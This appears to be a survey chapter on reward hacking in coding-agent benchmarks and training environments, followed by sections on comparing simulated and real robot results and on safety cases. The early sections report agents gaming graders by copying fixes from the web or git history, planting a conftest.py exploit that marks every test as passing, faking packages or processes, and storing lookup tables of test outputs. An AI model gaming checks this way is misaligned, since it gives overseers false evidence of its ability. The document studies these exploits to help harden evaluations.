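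Jain reports an audit by Cursor, which sells a coding agent, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. An AI agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that the model had found the fix on the web in 57% of them and in the git history in 9%. Cursor then sealed the git history and blocked all internet access except for software packages.

| Model on SWE-bench Pro | Open environment | Sealed environment |
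|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1% | 73.0% |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own model) | 74.7% | 54.0% |

Cursor changed access to the git history and the web at the same time, so the test does not separate their effects. The company has a commercial interest in how people rank coding agents and promotes its own private benchmark, but its model's score fell more than its competitor's in this test. The score of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by less than one point. NIST notes that such loopholes make comparisons unfair, because they penalise models that keep to the intended task.

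A model that copies a fix may still be able to write one itself. According to the auditing agent, 63% of Opus 4.8's successes, or about 55% of all tasks, relied on a fix it had looked up. Its score fell by only 14 points without access to the answers, so it still solved most of those tasks, or others in their place. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a leading model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them. Some of these passes may reflect memory, since the fixes were public before the models' training.

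The same weakness can distort the measurement of a model still in training. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a model that the AI company Poolside was training with reinforcement learning. Its score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%, without a similar jump on other benchmarks. The model had been finding reference solutions in the git history of the benchmark's tasks. When the team removed the history, it found further reward hacking.

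### Attacks on the grading process

An agent that can run commands may be able to interfere with the grader. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its weaknesses and write a working exploit. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for coding, web browsing and computer use. On nine of the ten, its exploits earned nearly perfect scores without solving any tasks.

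A nine-line exploit for SWE-bench Verified changes every test result to a pass. SWE-bench restores its own test files before grading but leaves new files in place, so a patch can add the exploit in a file named conftest.py, which Python's usual testing program loads automatically.

Wang and colleagues sort the flaws into eight classes:

- the agent and the grader share an environment;
- the agent can reach the answers;
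- the grader runs code that the agent supplied;
- text in an answer can manipulate a language model that acts as judge;
- the grader looks only for matching words;
- the scoring logic has gaps;
- the grader trusts output that the agent can alter;
- the agent has permissions it does not need.

The first and seventh were the most damaging because a single exploit usually worked on every task. However, BenchJack could read the grading code, so its results show how the benchmarks can be exploited, not how often models cheat on them.

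In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models only a task description and an instruction to find a shortcut. The models attacked 1,968 tasks that involve typing commands into a terminal, and succeeded on 323 (16%). One task required the agent to set up a virtual display with three screen resolutions. The models instead installed empty packages with the right names, started a dummy process with the right name, or replaced the program that reports resolutions with a script that printed the expected text. Blocking any one of these tricks would not have prevented the other two.

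*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, reports a higher count of 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860 (22%). For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, the count rose from 13 of 89 tasks to 47. Both papers report 3,632 successful attacks, so the increase may come from counting tasks differently, not from new attacks.

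The main defence is to grade the agent's work in a container the agent has never used. Dan and colleagues copy only the agent's patch into a new container and run the tests there. In the original setup, a script could earn full marks by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". In the new setup, that replacement isn't copied across. This doesn't stop a forgery inside the patch itself, so they also check patches for signs of one.

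In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some tests it had described to its models as simulations were connected to real outside systems. Developers must also check whether an environment is isolated.

### Faults found during a training run

The audits of benchmarks do not show what goes wrong when a model trains in many environments at once. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe this in unusual detail in *Avalon-M1*. Their company, General Reasoning, trained teams of AI agents in 147 environments, including coding tasks, games and forecasting. Every one to three days, the researchers checked between 10,000 and 100,000 recorded sessions for suspicious commands, crashes and clusters of identical scores. By the end, they had made 305 fixes in 114 environment repositories.

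| Type of fault | Example | Repositories fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Messages to the agent reveal the answer | Feedback lists the hidden tests by name | 60 |
| Technical failures end the session | The sandbox runs out of memory | 49 |
| The agent can submit again after the end | The environment grades the new answer too | 48 |
| Wrong grades and broken tasks | No answer can pass | 34 |
| Safeguards block honest work or hide results | The grader rejects a legitimate program | 23 |
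| A constant answer scores well | "Error" is the right answer to most questions | 16 |
| The agent hands the work to existing software | A server "written in Rust" runs a Python program | 15 |
| The agent can find the solution | The git history contains the fix | 14 |

A repository can appear in several rows. The table omits six other types of fault, including two that each needed fixes in 24 repositories. The counts show how many repositories needed a repair, not how often the agents exploited a fault.

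Several of the faults were in public training sets, so they bear on training environments directly rather than by analogy with benchmarks. SWE-Gym exposed later fixes through its git history. In another set, MiMo, the finished code was still on the repository's main branch for 519 of 2,698 tasks. R2E-Gym included tasks with no description.

When Zarov and colleagues blocked one way of getting the answers, agents often found another. After they removed the git history from a set called OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 sessions in one audit downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub. Those sessions earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others, which creates a strong incentive for agents to learn to download during training.

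In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. They had access to the test programs and an existing compiler. One agent ran that compiler on all the programs and stored the results in a table. The grader changed names and spacing in the programs to detect such tables, much as Helff and colleagues had renamed the trains in their puzzles. The agent's table ignored names and spacing, so it still matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Deeper changes to the programs made the table fail 98.6% of the time. Zarov and colleagues consider writing new programs for each test the only complete solution.

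Some faults penalised good work. The trainer can discard a session that crashes without a score, but if the environment records the crash as a score of zero, the policy learns from it as though the work had been bad. Zarov and colleagues warn that these false zeros are not random, because some ways of working cause more crashes than others.

### Repairs and what they left behind

Language models can easily write more tests to strengthen a weak test suite, but those tests can be wrong. When Rajan had a model write tests to block the exploits in SWE-bench Verified, 65 of the 105 tests with a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. Adding such a test to block incorrect patches would make the grader reject correct ones as well.

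In one run, another model checked whether new tests had repaired eight hackable tasks. It classified seven as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Rajan therefore accepts a new test only if the reference solution passes it and the wrong patch fails it. Under this rule, later work produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in SWE-smith's data.

Zhong and colleagues automated the whole cycle with three AI agents. A hacker looks for an exploit, a fixer changes the grader to block it, and a solver attempts the task honestly to check that a correct answer still passes. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails or the budget runs out. The table shows how a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, performed before and after the repairs, both when attacking without hints and when working honestly.

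| Environment | Successful attacks, before → after | Honest attempts accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| KernelBench, with no solver | 76% → 0% | 98% → 0% |
| KernelBench, after corrections | 76% → 0% | 98% → 98% |
| Terminal-Bench, June 2026 | 39% → 17% | 76% → 65% |
| Terminal-Bench, October 2026 | 23% → 8% | 81% → 79% |

The first row shows why the solver matters. KernelBench tasks require fast code for graphics processors. To save time, Zhong and colleagues checked repairs to its grader only against a reference solution, which did not use the standard method of loading such code. The fixer blocked that method along with the exploits, so the repaired grader rejected every honest attempt. Relaxing two of the defences let the honest attempts pass again and still blocked all the test attacks.

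The two Terminal-Bench rows come from different sets of tasks, so they are not directly comparable. In the October version, Zeng and colleagues moved grading to a separate sandbox before the cycle began and replayed known correct solutions after each repair. The tasks remained much less protected against an attacker that could read the grading code. With that access, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 99% of attempts before the repairs and 63% afterwards.

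Repairing the grader cannot fix every task. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, the result looks the same as ordinary deletion, so no test of the final state can distinguish them. Wang and colleagues found a similar limit on a larger scale. Their patches stopped almost all of BenchJack's original exploits, but when they ran the tool again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half in only four of the patched benchmarks. Those four already kept the agent and the grader well separated. Three rounds of repair brought the share below 10% in all four and to zero in two.

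In the largest manual repair, Dan and colleagues from Scale AI and Reflection AI repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The work involved 23 engineers, who spent 404 hours on it. The main fault was in the grading setup or the container in 247 of the 480 tasks, and in another 141 the tests required something the instructions did not state. When the engineers rewrote an instruction, a colleague who had not seen the original task or the reference solution had to solve the task from the new text. Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the 642 tasks in the final version, and at least one model passes each task, so rejection of correct solutions is no longer a serious problem in this benchmark.

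In November 2026, Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the repaired benchmark and found that 23 still accepted a wrong patch. One patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two inputs used in the tests. The engineers who repaired the benchmark had left most of the tests unchanged. They discarded 33 tasks for weak tests and added one check to another task, but wrote no other new tests. One of the two audits that guided them compared the instructions, tests and reference solutions without running any code. The other examined failed attempts, which do not include wrong patches that pass the tests.

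## Comparing simulated results with real ones

An audit can expose a grader that rewards wrong patches, but reading a simulator's code can't show whether the real floor is as slippery as the simulated one. To check that, engineers run the same policies in simulation and in the real world and compare the results. This comparison validates the simulator only for a particular use.

The comparison is most informative when each real run is paired with a simulated run that starts from the same conditions. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) describes one way to do this for a robot arm. The simulator sets the objects' starting positions, a screen overlays the simulated image on the live camera image, and an operator moves the real objects until the two match.

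### Robots that slid along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, proposed a single number for the comparison, the sim-versus-real correlation coefficient. Suppose n policies have simulated scores s₁ to sₙ and real scores t₁ to tₙ, with averages s̄ and t̄. The coefficient is the ordinary Pearson correlation between the two lists:

Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √(Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²).

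The Pearson correlation between policies' simulated and real scores is 1 if the points on a plot of real against simulated scores lie on a rising straight line, and near 0 if the scores have no linear relation. It is negative if policies that do better in simulation tend to do worse in reality.

Kadian and colleagues compared simulated and real results for nine navigation policies they had trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat, a simulator of indoor spaces. They arranged cardboard obstacles in a laboratory in three layouts and scanned each layout into the simulator. Each policy drove five routes three times in each layout, both on a real robot and in simulation, for a total of 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about six minutes each, or about 40.5 hours in total.

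The simulator first ran with settings close to those of a public competition held in 2019. Nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the robot varied widely, and the correlation between the two rates was only 0.18. One cause was the way Habitat handled collisions. A simulated robot that hit a wall slid along it, and the policies had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped when it touched a wall.

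Kadian and colleagues then tried 22 combinations of settings, with sliding on or off and eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination had sliding off and no random error. The competition settings also had no random error, so the whole improvement came from turning off sliding. The path score in the table is higher for successful runs whose routes are closer to the shortest one.

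| | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| Correlation for path score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order, out of 36 | 9 | 5 |
| Average simulated path score (real average: 0.57) | 0.67 | 0.52 |

The correlation of 0.844 is probably somewhat optimistic for new policies, because Kadian and colleagues chose the settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine. The simulator also matched the robot best without random error, which is odd because no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their model of the error was wrong.

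Their figures also fit the argument that training favours policies whose returns the simulator overestimates. Three of the nine policies were trained with sliding on. When sliding was also on in the test, the simulator overstated these policies' path scores by 0.16 on average, compared with 0.08 for the six trained with sliding off. The three were also trained without random movement errors, so sliding may not explain the whole difference.

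### A general benchmark and a matched simulator

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*, asked whether simulation could help developers choose a vision network, the part of a policy that converts camera images into useful features. They tested five networks on four real tasks, including pushing a cube and opening a drawer. The networks' scores on CortexBench, a general suite of 17 simulated tasks, had a correlation of −0.475 with the real results. They also built simulations of their own tasks, with matching robots, objects, camera positions and amounts of training data. Scores in these simulations had a correlation of 0.895 with the real results.

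That figure partly reflects differences between the tasks. Each of the 20 data points combines one network with one task, and some tasks are much harder than others. The networks succeeded at least 80% of the time at reaching a position, but less than half the time at pushing the cube, both in simulation and in reality. Such differences raise the correlation even if the simulator ranks the networks poorly. The correlation is between 0.66 and 0.79 when calculated separately for each task from the published success rates.

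The simulated and real scores also came from different policies, one set trained on simulated demonstrations and the other on real ones. When Silwal and colleagues moved the simulation-trained policies to the real robots, success at reaching a position fell from 80–97% to zero with all five vision networks. The comparison therefore supports using the simulator to choose a vision network, but not running a policy trained in simulation on a real robot. The exception was a fifth task, in which a robot had to find the place shown in a photograph. Its policies had trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, and the best one succeeded in nine of ten real runs.

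### Robot arms from 2024 to 2026

Most later comparisons involve robot arms controlled by vision-language-action policies, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced SIMPLER, a set of physics simulations with photographs of real rooms as backgrounds. *PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt whole scenes in three dimensions from short videos. *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) replaced the physics simulation with a neural network that generates video of what the robot's cameras would show. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared SIMPLER with two other physics simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM, using the same policies in all three.

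| Simulator | Policies | Trials | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, original study | 6 | About 1,500 episodes on two types of robot; the correlation is for one of the two | 0.924 |
| PolaRiS | 4 | 20 real and 50 simulated per policy in each of six scenes | 0.9 |
| RoboWorld | 8 | 4,186 simulated, compared with an existing real-world ranking | 0.989 |
| SIMPLER, 2026 comparison | 5 | 1,115 real and 11,800 simulated across the three simulators | 0.402 |
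| VLA-Arena, 2026 comparison | 5 | as above | 0.725 |
| REALM, 2026 comparison | 5 | as above | 0.785 |

SIMPLER's correlation was 0.924 in one study and 0.402 in the other. The second study used newer policies, a different robot arm and different tasks, so the correlation depends on the policies and tasks tested as well as on the simulator. Three of the six policies in the original study were versions of the same policy, taken at the start of training, 15% of the way through and at the end. Almost any simulator can rank a policy from the start of training below a fully trained one, and such a wide spread of ability raises the correlation.

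Because the Pearson correlation depends on this spread, Li and colleagues added a measure called the mean maximum rank violation. When the simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order, the error is the gap in their real performance. The measure takes each policy's largest error and averages these over all the policies. Swapping policies with real success rates of 0.80 and 0.30 therefore counts for much more than swapping policies with rates of 0.80 and 0.78. SIMPLER scored 0.056 on the six policies in the original study, and a perfect score is 0.

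Making a simulator more realistic in only some respects can make it less accurate. In a test with drawers, the average gap between simulated and real success was 0.27 before any visual corrections. When Li and colleagues corrected the colours and textures of the drawer and the robot but not the background, the gap grew to 0.33. When they corrected all three, it fell to 0.14. They suspect that a mismatch between parts of the image confuses the policies.

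The results for PolaRiS show the same contrast between general and matched simulators. On Libero, a widely used simulated benchmark, nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some did well on the real robot and others did poorly. PolaRiS ranked them well, with a correlation of at least 0.81 in every scene. However, Jain and colleagues first had to train each policy briefly on about 350 simulated demonstrations so that small visual differences would not mislead it. The simulated scores therefore measure slightly altered policies, and applying them to the originals assumes that this training changed nothing important.

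RoboWorld's correlation of 0.989 between simulated and real scores depends on how the runs are scored. The real scores come from RoboArena, a ranking based on trials in many real settings. For the simulated scores, a language model, GPT-4o, grades each run from 0 to 5 based on frames from the generated video. The grades include partial credit for runs in which the video went wrong, for instance when an object vanished after the robot touched it. When Jeon and colleagues counted only complete successes, the correlation fell to 0.901, and with a different language model as judge it was 0.876. They say that video simulators still have trouble with long tasks and with objects the robot touches for a long time.

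*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 for another video simulator, based on six policies with 90 matched sessions each. The simulator receives the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, then predicts what follows. The policy never responds to the simulated images, so the test does not cover closed-loop use, where one wrong image can lead to a wrong action and then a worse image.

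All these correlations come from a handful of policies. The 2026 comparison used five, which makes its correlations very uncertain. For example, when the experimenters changed the lighting and image quality, REALM's correlation with the real results was 0.67, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of −0.5 to 0.98.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* also examines whether policies fail for the same reasons in simulation as on a real robot, which matters more for safety than whether they rank in the same order. The experiments varied the scene's appearance, its layout, the wording of the instruction and the objects. On the real robot, unfamiliar objects hurt performance most and changes in appearance hurt it least. REALM reproduced this pattern, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance most by far. An engineer relying on VLA-Arena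 might therefore have worked on handling layout changes when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem.

Here too, brief training in the simulator brought simulated results closer to real ones. Ten demonstrations per task gave the best match, and the average correlation for REALM after training was 0.878. With twenty demonstrations, the pattern of failures matched reality less well than with no extra training, probably because the policies had begun to memorise the simulated tasks.

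### Why a good ranking does not give a failure rate

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still overrate every one of them, as these invented figures show.

| Policy | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 85% |
| C | 70% | 90% |
| D | 80% | 95% |

The points lie on a straight line, so the correlation is exactly 1, and the mean maximum rank violation is 0. A developer who wants the best policy would correctly choose D. But if a safety rule allows failures in at most 5% of runs, D barely passes in simulation, although it fails in 20% of real runs. The correlation doesn't measure this gap because its formula subtracts each list's average and divides by its spread, so adding the same amount to every simulated score doesn't change the result.

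Learned simulators have shown this kind of error. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) describes a test of two video simulators with three policies. Both simulators made the tasks easier than they were on the real robot, even the one whose scores correlated better with the real results. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports why such simulators can overestimate success. Its experiments compared the outcomes in generated videos with those in a physics simulator, which was used in place of a real robot. Earlier video models often showed the robot completing the task after a failed grasp. A line fitted to their results predicts about 18% success for a policy whose true rate is 10%.

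An error that turns failures into successes is the worst kind for a safety claim. *DreamTrue* introduces a model that reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. An error of 7.1 points may be small enough to tell a good policy from a poor one, but it is far too large to check that a policy fails at most 1% of the time.

An engineer could try to correct for the bias by fitting a line to earlier policies' scores and using it to predict real scores from simulated ones, but individual policies may lie well off the line. After Kadian and colleagues turned off sliding, one policy still had a path score of 0.37 in simulation and 0.53 on the robot, even though the overall correlation was 0.875. Li and colleagues say that SIMPLER aims to reproduce the relative performance of policies, not their exact behaviour.

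### Correcting many simulated runs with a few real ones

To estimate how well one particular policy performs, engineers can measure the simulator's error for that policy and subtract it. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, present a method called SureSim that does this in four steps:

1. Draw a large number of situations at random from those in which the robot will work.
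2. Run the policy in simulation in all of them.
3. Choose a small number of these situations at random, and run the policy there on the real robot as well.
4. Add the average simulated score to the average difference, real minus simulated, in the paired trials.

The estimate equals the true score on average, however bad the simulator is, because the second term cancels the simulator's bias. The simulator's quality affects only how much the estimate varies by chance.

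Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of a very large number of simulated runs. Engineers repeat 50 of them on the real robot. The outcomes agree in 48 runs, and in the other two the policy succeeds only in simulation. The average difference, real minus simulated, is −2/50 = −0.04, so the corrected estimate of the real success rate is 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. The table compares the standard error of this estimate, the typical size of its chance error, with those of two alternatives. In the last row, the simulated and real outcomes have the same success rates as before but are unrelated.

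| Method | Variance per trial | Standard error with 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Real trials alone | 0.86 × 0.14 = 0.120 | 0.049 |
| Corrected simulation | 0.04 − 0.04² = 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Corrected simulation, outcomes unrelated | 0.120 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.210 | 0.065 |

Without the simulator, the engineers would need about 157 real trials to reach a standard error of 0.028. If simulated and real outcomes were unrelated, they would do better to ignore the simulator, because subtracting its results would only add noise. The correction reduces the standard error when the correlation between simulated and real outcomes is more than half the ratio of the simulated standard deviation to the real one, or about 0.43 here. This correlation is across the trials of a single policy, so a simulator that ranks policies almost perfectly may still be unable to predict which of one policy's runs will fail.

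The figure of 0.028 is uncertain because it is based on only two disagreements. With none, the same formula would have given a standard error of zero, which is too low. SureSim therefore uses a more conservative calculation, whose confidence intervals are valid for any number of trials as long as the scores have known limits.

Badithela and colleagues tested the method with two policies on a robot arm that picks up toy food and kitchen items. The first policy had learned only to put a tomato on a plate, and they tested how well it handled other objects. The second was π₀, a general-purpose policy, which they tested with objects in different starting positions. Each estimate used 60 paired trials.

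| Policy | Correlation across trials | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real trials saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato policy | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | over 25% |
| π₀, four positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | over 20% |
| π₀, three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | none |

Based on the variances alone, the saving for the tomato policy would be nearly half. The actual saving was smaller, probably because the cautious intervals are somewhat less precise. More simulation would not have helped much, because the remaining uncertainty came from the 60 paired trials. In a test with up to 50,000 simulated runs, the intervals had almost stopped shrinking by 5,000.

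The last row is the most relevant to safety. From the three easier positions, π₀ had an average real score of 0.98 out of 1, so there was hardly any variation for the simulator to predict. Its average simulated score was 0.93, and the extra simulated failures did not coincide with the real ones. The real scores of a policy that is nearly safe enough to use will usually vary just as little, so the method helps least when the required failure rate is lowest.

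The guarantee also depends on drawing the simulated and real situations from the same distribution. Badithela and colleagues had about 120 real objects, but used objects from existing 3D model libraries for the additional simulated runs. In the test with four positions, π₀'s average simulated score was 0.82 on the paired objects and 0.77 on the library objects. The correction would therefore give an estimate of about 0.78, while the real trials alone gave 0.83. If the library objects are harder than the real ones, the lower estimate is wrong, and running more paired trials on the original objects would not reveal the error.

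### Rare failures and later policies

Engineers can learn little about rare events from paired trials. If the real robot fails once in 10,000 runs for a reason that the simulator omits, 50 paired trials have a 0.5% chance of including such a failure. To show with 95% confidence that failures of this kind occur in fewer than one run in 1,000, engineers would need about 3,000 paired trials with no such failure. At six minutes per run, as in the navigation study, those trials would take 300 hours on the robot.

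Engineers would find problems sooner if they chose the most dangerous-looking situations for the real trials. But SureSim's simple average assumes the situations are chosen at random, so they would have to weight the results, as in importance sampling. Some situations are also too dangerous for real trials. To protect the robot, Kadian and colleagues ended any run with more than 40 collisions, even in a room full of cardboard boxes.

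A simulator can test policies in places where real trials are impossible, but those results can't be compared with real ones. Jeon and colleagues edited photographs of ordinary rooms to look like spacecraft, mines and nuclear facilities, then tested the same policies there in RoboWorld. They report a correlation of 0.970 with the RoboArena ranking, which comes from ordinary surroundings. The new backgrounds therefore barely changed the order of the policies, but this is not evidence of how a robot would behave in a real nuclear facility.

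Policies trained after the comparison may also find errors in the simulator that the earlier ones never used. If Kadian and colleagues had tested only policies that kept well away from walls, sliding would have made no difference and the simulator would have passed, but a policy trained in it later could still have learned to slide. The high correlations for robot arms are especially weak evidence that a simulator is free of such errors, because those policies learned mainly from recordings of real robots and had little or no opportunity to adapt to the simulator's mistakes. Reinforcement learning in a simulator gives a policy millions of chances to do so.

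The worst-case bound on model error covers future policies, but it requires the largest error over all states and actions. Paired trials measure errors only in the states and actions that the tested policies reach. Engineers who retrain a policy in the simulator therefore need new paired trials with the new policy, particularly in situations that it visits more often than earlier policies did.

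## Combining the evidence in a safety argument

Paired trials can show that a simulator is accurate in the situations some policies reach, and a proof can show that a policy is safe if its environment model is right. Engineers have to combine such results to conclude that a robot is safe. They do this in a safety case, a structured argument from evidence to a claim about a system in a stated use.

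For the cart beside the drop, the main claim might be that it falls on at most 1% of its trips across a particular warehouse floor. Two narrower claims would support it:

- In the simulator, the policy falls on at most 1% of trips.
- The simulator does not understate the chance of a fall on that floor.

The engineer who approved the cart had evidence only for the first claim. In a written safety case, the second would have had no evidence beside it, and a reviewer could have asked for real runs.

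### The problem in 2017 and 2018

In 2017 van Wesel and Goodloe, writing for NASA, called for work towards safety cases for machine learning. They offered no general solution and described the field as mostly unexplored, but they did explain that claims about a learning algorithm rest on assumptions about its data, which depend on assumptions about the sensors, which in turn depend on assumptions about the environment. A sensor may be accurate only within a certain temperature range, so a cold day can undermine every claim that relies on its data.

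One assumption behind their automatic gearbox is that the car never climbs a slope steeper than 20%. They recommended monitoring such assumptions during use, and an accelerometer could monitor this one. They also warned that continued learning after deployment invalidates the earlier verification.

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined a safety case for policies that keep learning. They argued that such a system is acceptably safe if it is always in one of four conditions: operating safely, changing its behaviour safely in response to rewards, moving safely to a fail-safe state, or already in that state. They left the evidence for these claims to later work.

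They also made the balance between reward and cost (the penalty for bad outcomes) part of the safety argument. If the costs are too high, the policy may be too cautious to be useful; if too low, it may take unacceptable risks. The designer therefore has to justify the reward function as well as test the resulting policy.

### AMLAS-RL, stage by stage

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure for addressing these concerns, called AMLAS-RL. It adapts AMLAS, a method for building safety cases for models that learn from labelled data. Each of AMLAS-RL's six stages produces evidence and part of the argument, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage after a failure. The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, in an area with eight unsafe zones and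 an obstacle.

**Stage 1: scope.** Developers describe the environment the system will operate in and decide which safety requirements the policy must meet. The vehicle had to reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The 20-step limit came from an analysis of hazards to the cargo.

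In stage 2, developers translate the system's requirements into requirements for the policy. These usually concern the closed loop rather than single actions. The policy controlled all of the vehicle's movements, so the three requirements needed no translation.

**Stage 3, the data stage,** raises most of the questions about the environment because the simulator generates the training data. The simulator's dynamics must match the real ones, the situations it simulates must cover the intended use, and its sensor readings must resemble those of the deployed system. The training plan must also make the policy explore widely enough. In the example, Imrie and colleagues assumed that the simulator, Safety-Gymnasium, captured the vehicle and its surroundings "perfectly".

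In stage 4, training, developers design the reward, train the policy and test it. They also record their design choices, which helps if the policy later turns out to be reward hacking. The vehicle earned rewards for getting closer to the goal and penalties for collisions and for entering unsafe zones. It met all three requirements in the developers' own tests.

In stage 5, verification, a separate team tests the policy using a plan the developers have not seen. For the vehicle, the team ran tests from random starting positions and from positions 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also built a Markov chain from 5,000 simulated runs and analysed it with a model checker.

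| | Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal with energy left | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues recommended returning to Stage 3.

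In stage 6, deployment, developers test the policy as part of the complete system in its operating environment. The vehicle did not reach this stage. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a policy that always drives in reverse, which might reach the goal but damage the cargo.

The passing results are weak evidence that the requirements are met. The measured success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could be below 60%. The shortfall near the obstacle could also be due to chance, since the interval for the success rate there is about 51% to 64%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the tests measured averages, so some missions may have exceeded the limit even where the average was 15.94. Where the average was 23.48, some missions must have exceeded it. Every result came from the same simulator, so agreement between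 them is not evidence of how a real vehicle would behave.

### What regulators require of a simulator

Road-vehicle rules already set conditions for using a simulator as safety evidence. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 covers the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. According to the 2022 text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, a manufacturer must:

- state the simulator's purpose, assumptions and limits;
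- test its code, estimate its numerical errors and search for inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour;
- compare it with the real world across as much of the intended conditions of use as possible, and justify the permitted difference;
- estimate the uncertainty of its results and add suitable safety margins;
- store every version used to produce certification data, and trace the data to that version.

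The approval authority assesses the documents and may carry out physical tests. The assessment defines the "envelope" within which the simulator can support a safety claim. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which is in force, amended the 2022 regulation in March 2026.

A broader UN regulation, No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), it will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries concerned object within six months. A companion global technical regulation is meant for a separate group of countries that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country must decide through its own procedures whether to adopt it. UN News (2026) reports that the new rules require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria.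 Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, says that virtual tests used to confirm a manufacturer's claims should stay within the simulator's scope and capability.

The EU's simulator requirements apply to simulators used to test a driving system, regardless of how the system was built. They therefore cover a simulator used to test a policy trained by reinforcement learning, but not one used only to train it. An accurate, separate test simulator could reveal faults that the policy learned in training. If the same simulator is used for training and testing, its errors affect both, so they have to be found by comparing the simulator with the real world.

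Aviation rules are less advanced. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025). According to Unmanned Airspace, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for a later extension. EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to specific areas of aviation.

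### How the two analyses constrain each other

The EU's idea of an envelope also suggests how to combine evidence about the policy with evidence about the environment. Suppose engineers have validated an environment model in a region V of states, where its model error is at most e. They can treat leaving V as a failure, since they have no evidence about what happens outside it. For a run of H steps that starts in V, the earlier bound on model error then gives

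P(real failure) ≤ P(failure or leaving V in the model) + H·e.

The first term on the right comes from analysing the policy, and the second from validating the environment. Suppose a robot fails or leaves V in 0.2% of 100-step runs in the model, and e is 0.00003. The real failure probability is then at most 0.002 + 100 × 0.00003 = 0.005, which satisfies a limit of 0.01. If the bound on each term holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence.

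Suppose the engineers retrain the robot to work faster. In the model, the new policy fails in 0.1% of runs but leaves V in 3%. The bound rises to at least 0.033, so the argument no longer shows that the policy meets the limit, even though the new policy may be safer. The engineers can validate the model in a larger region or block actions that lead out of V. Blocking actions changes the policy's behaviour, so they must then analyse it again.

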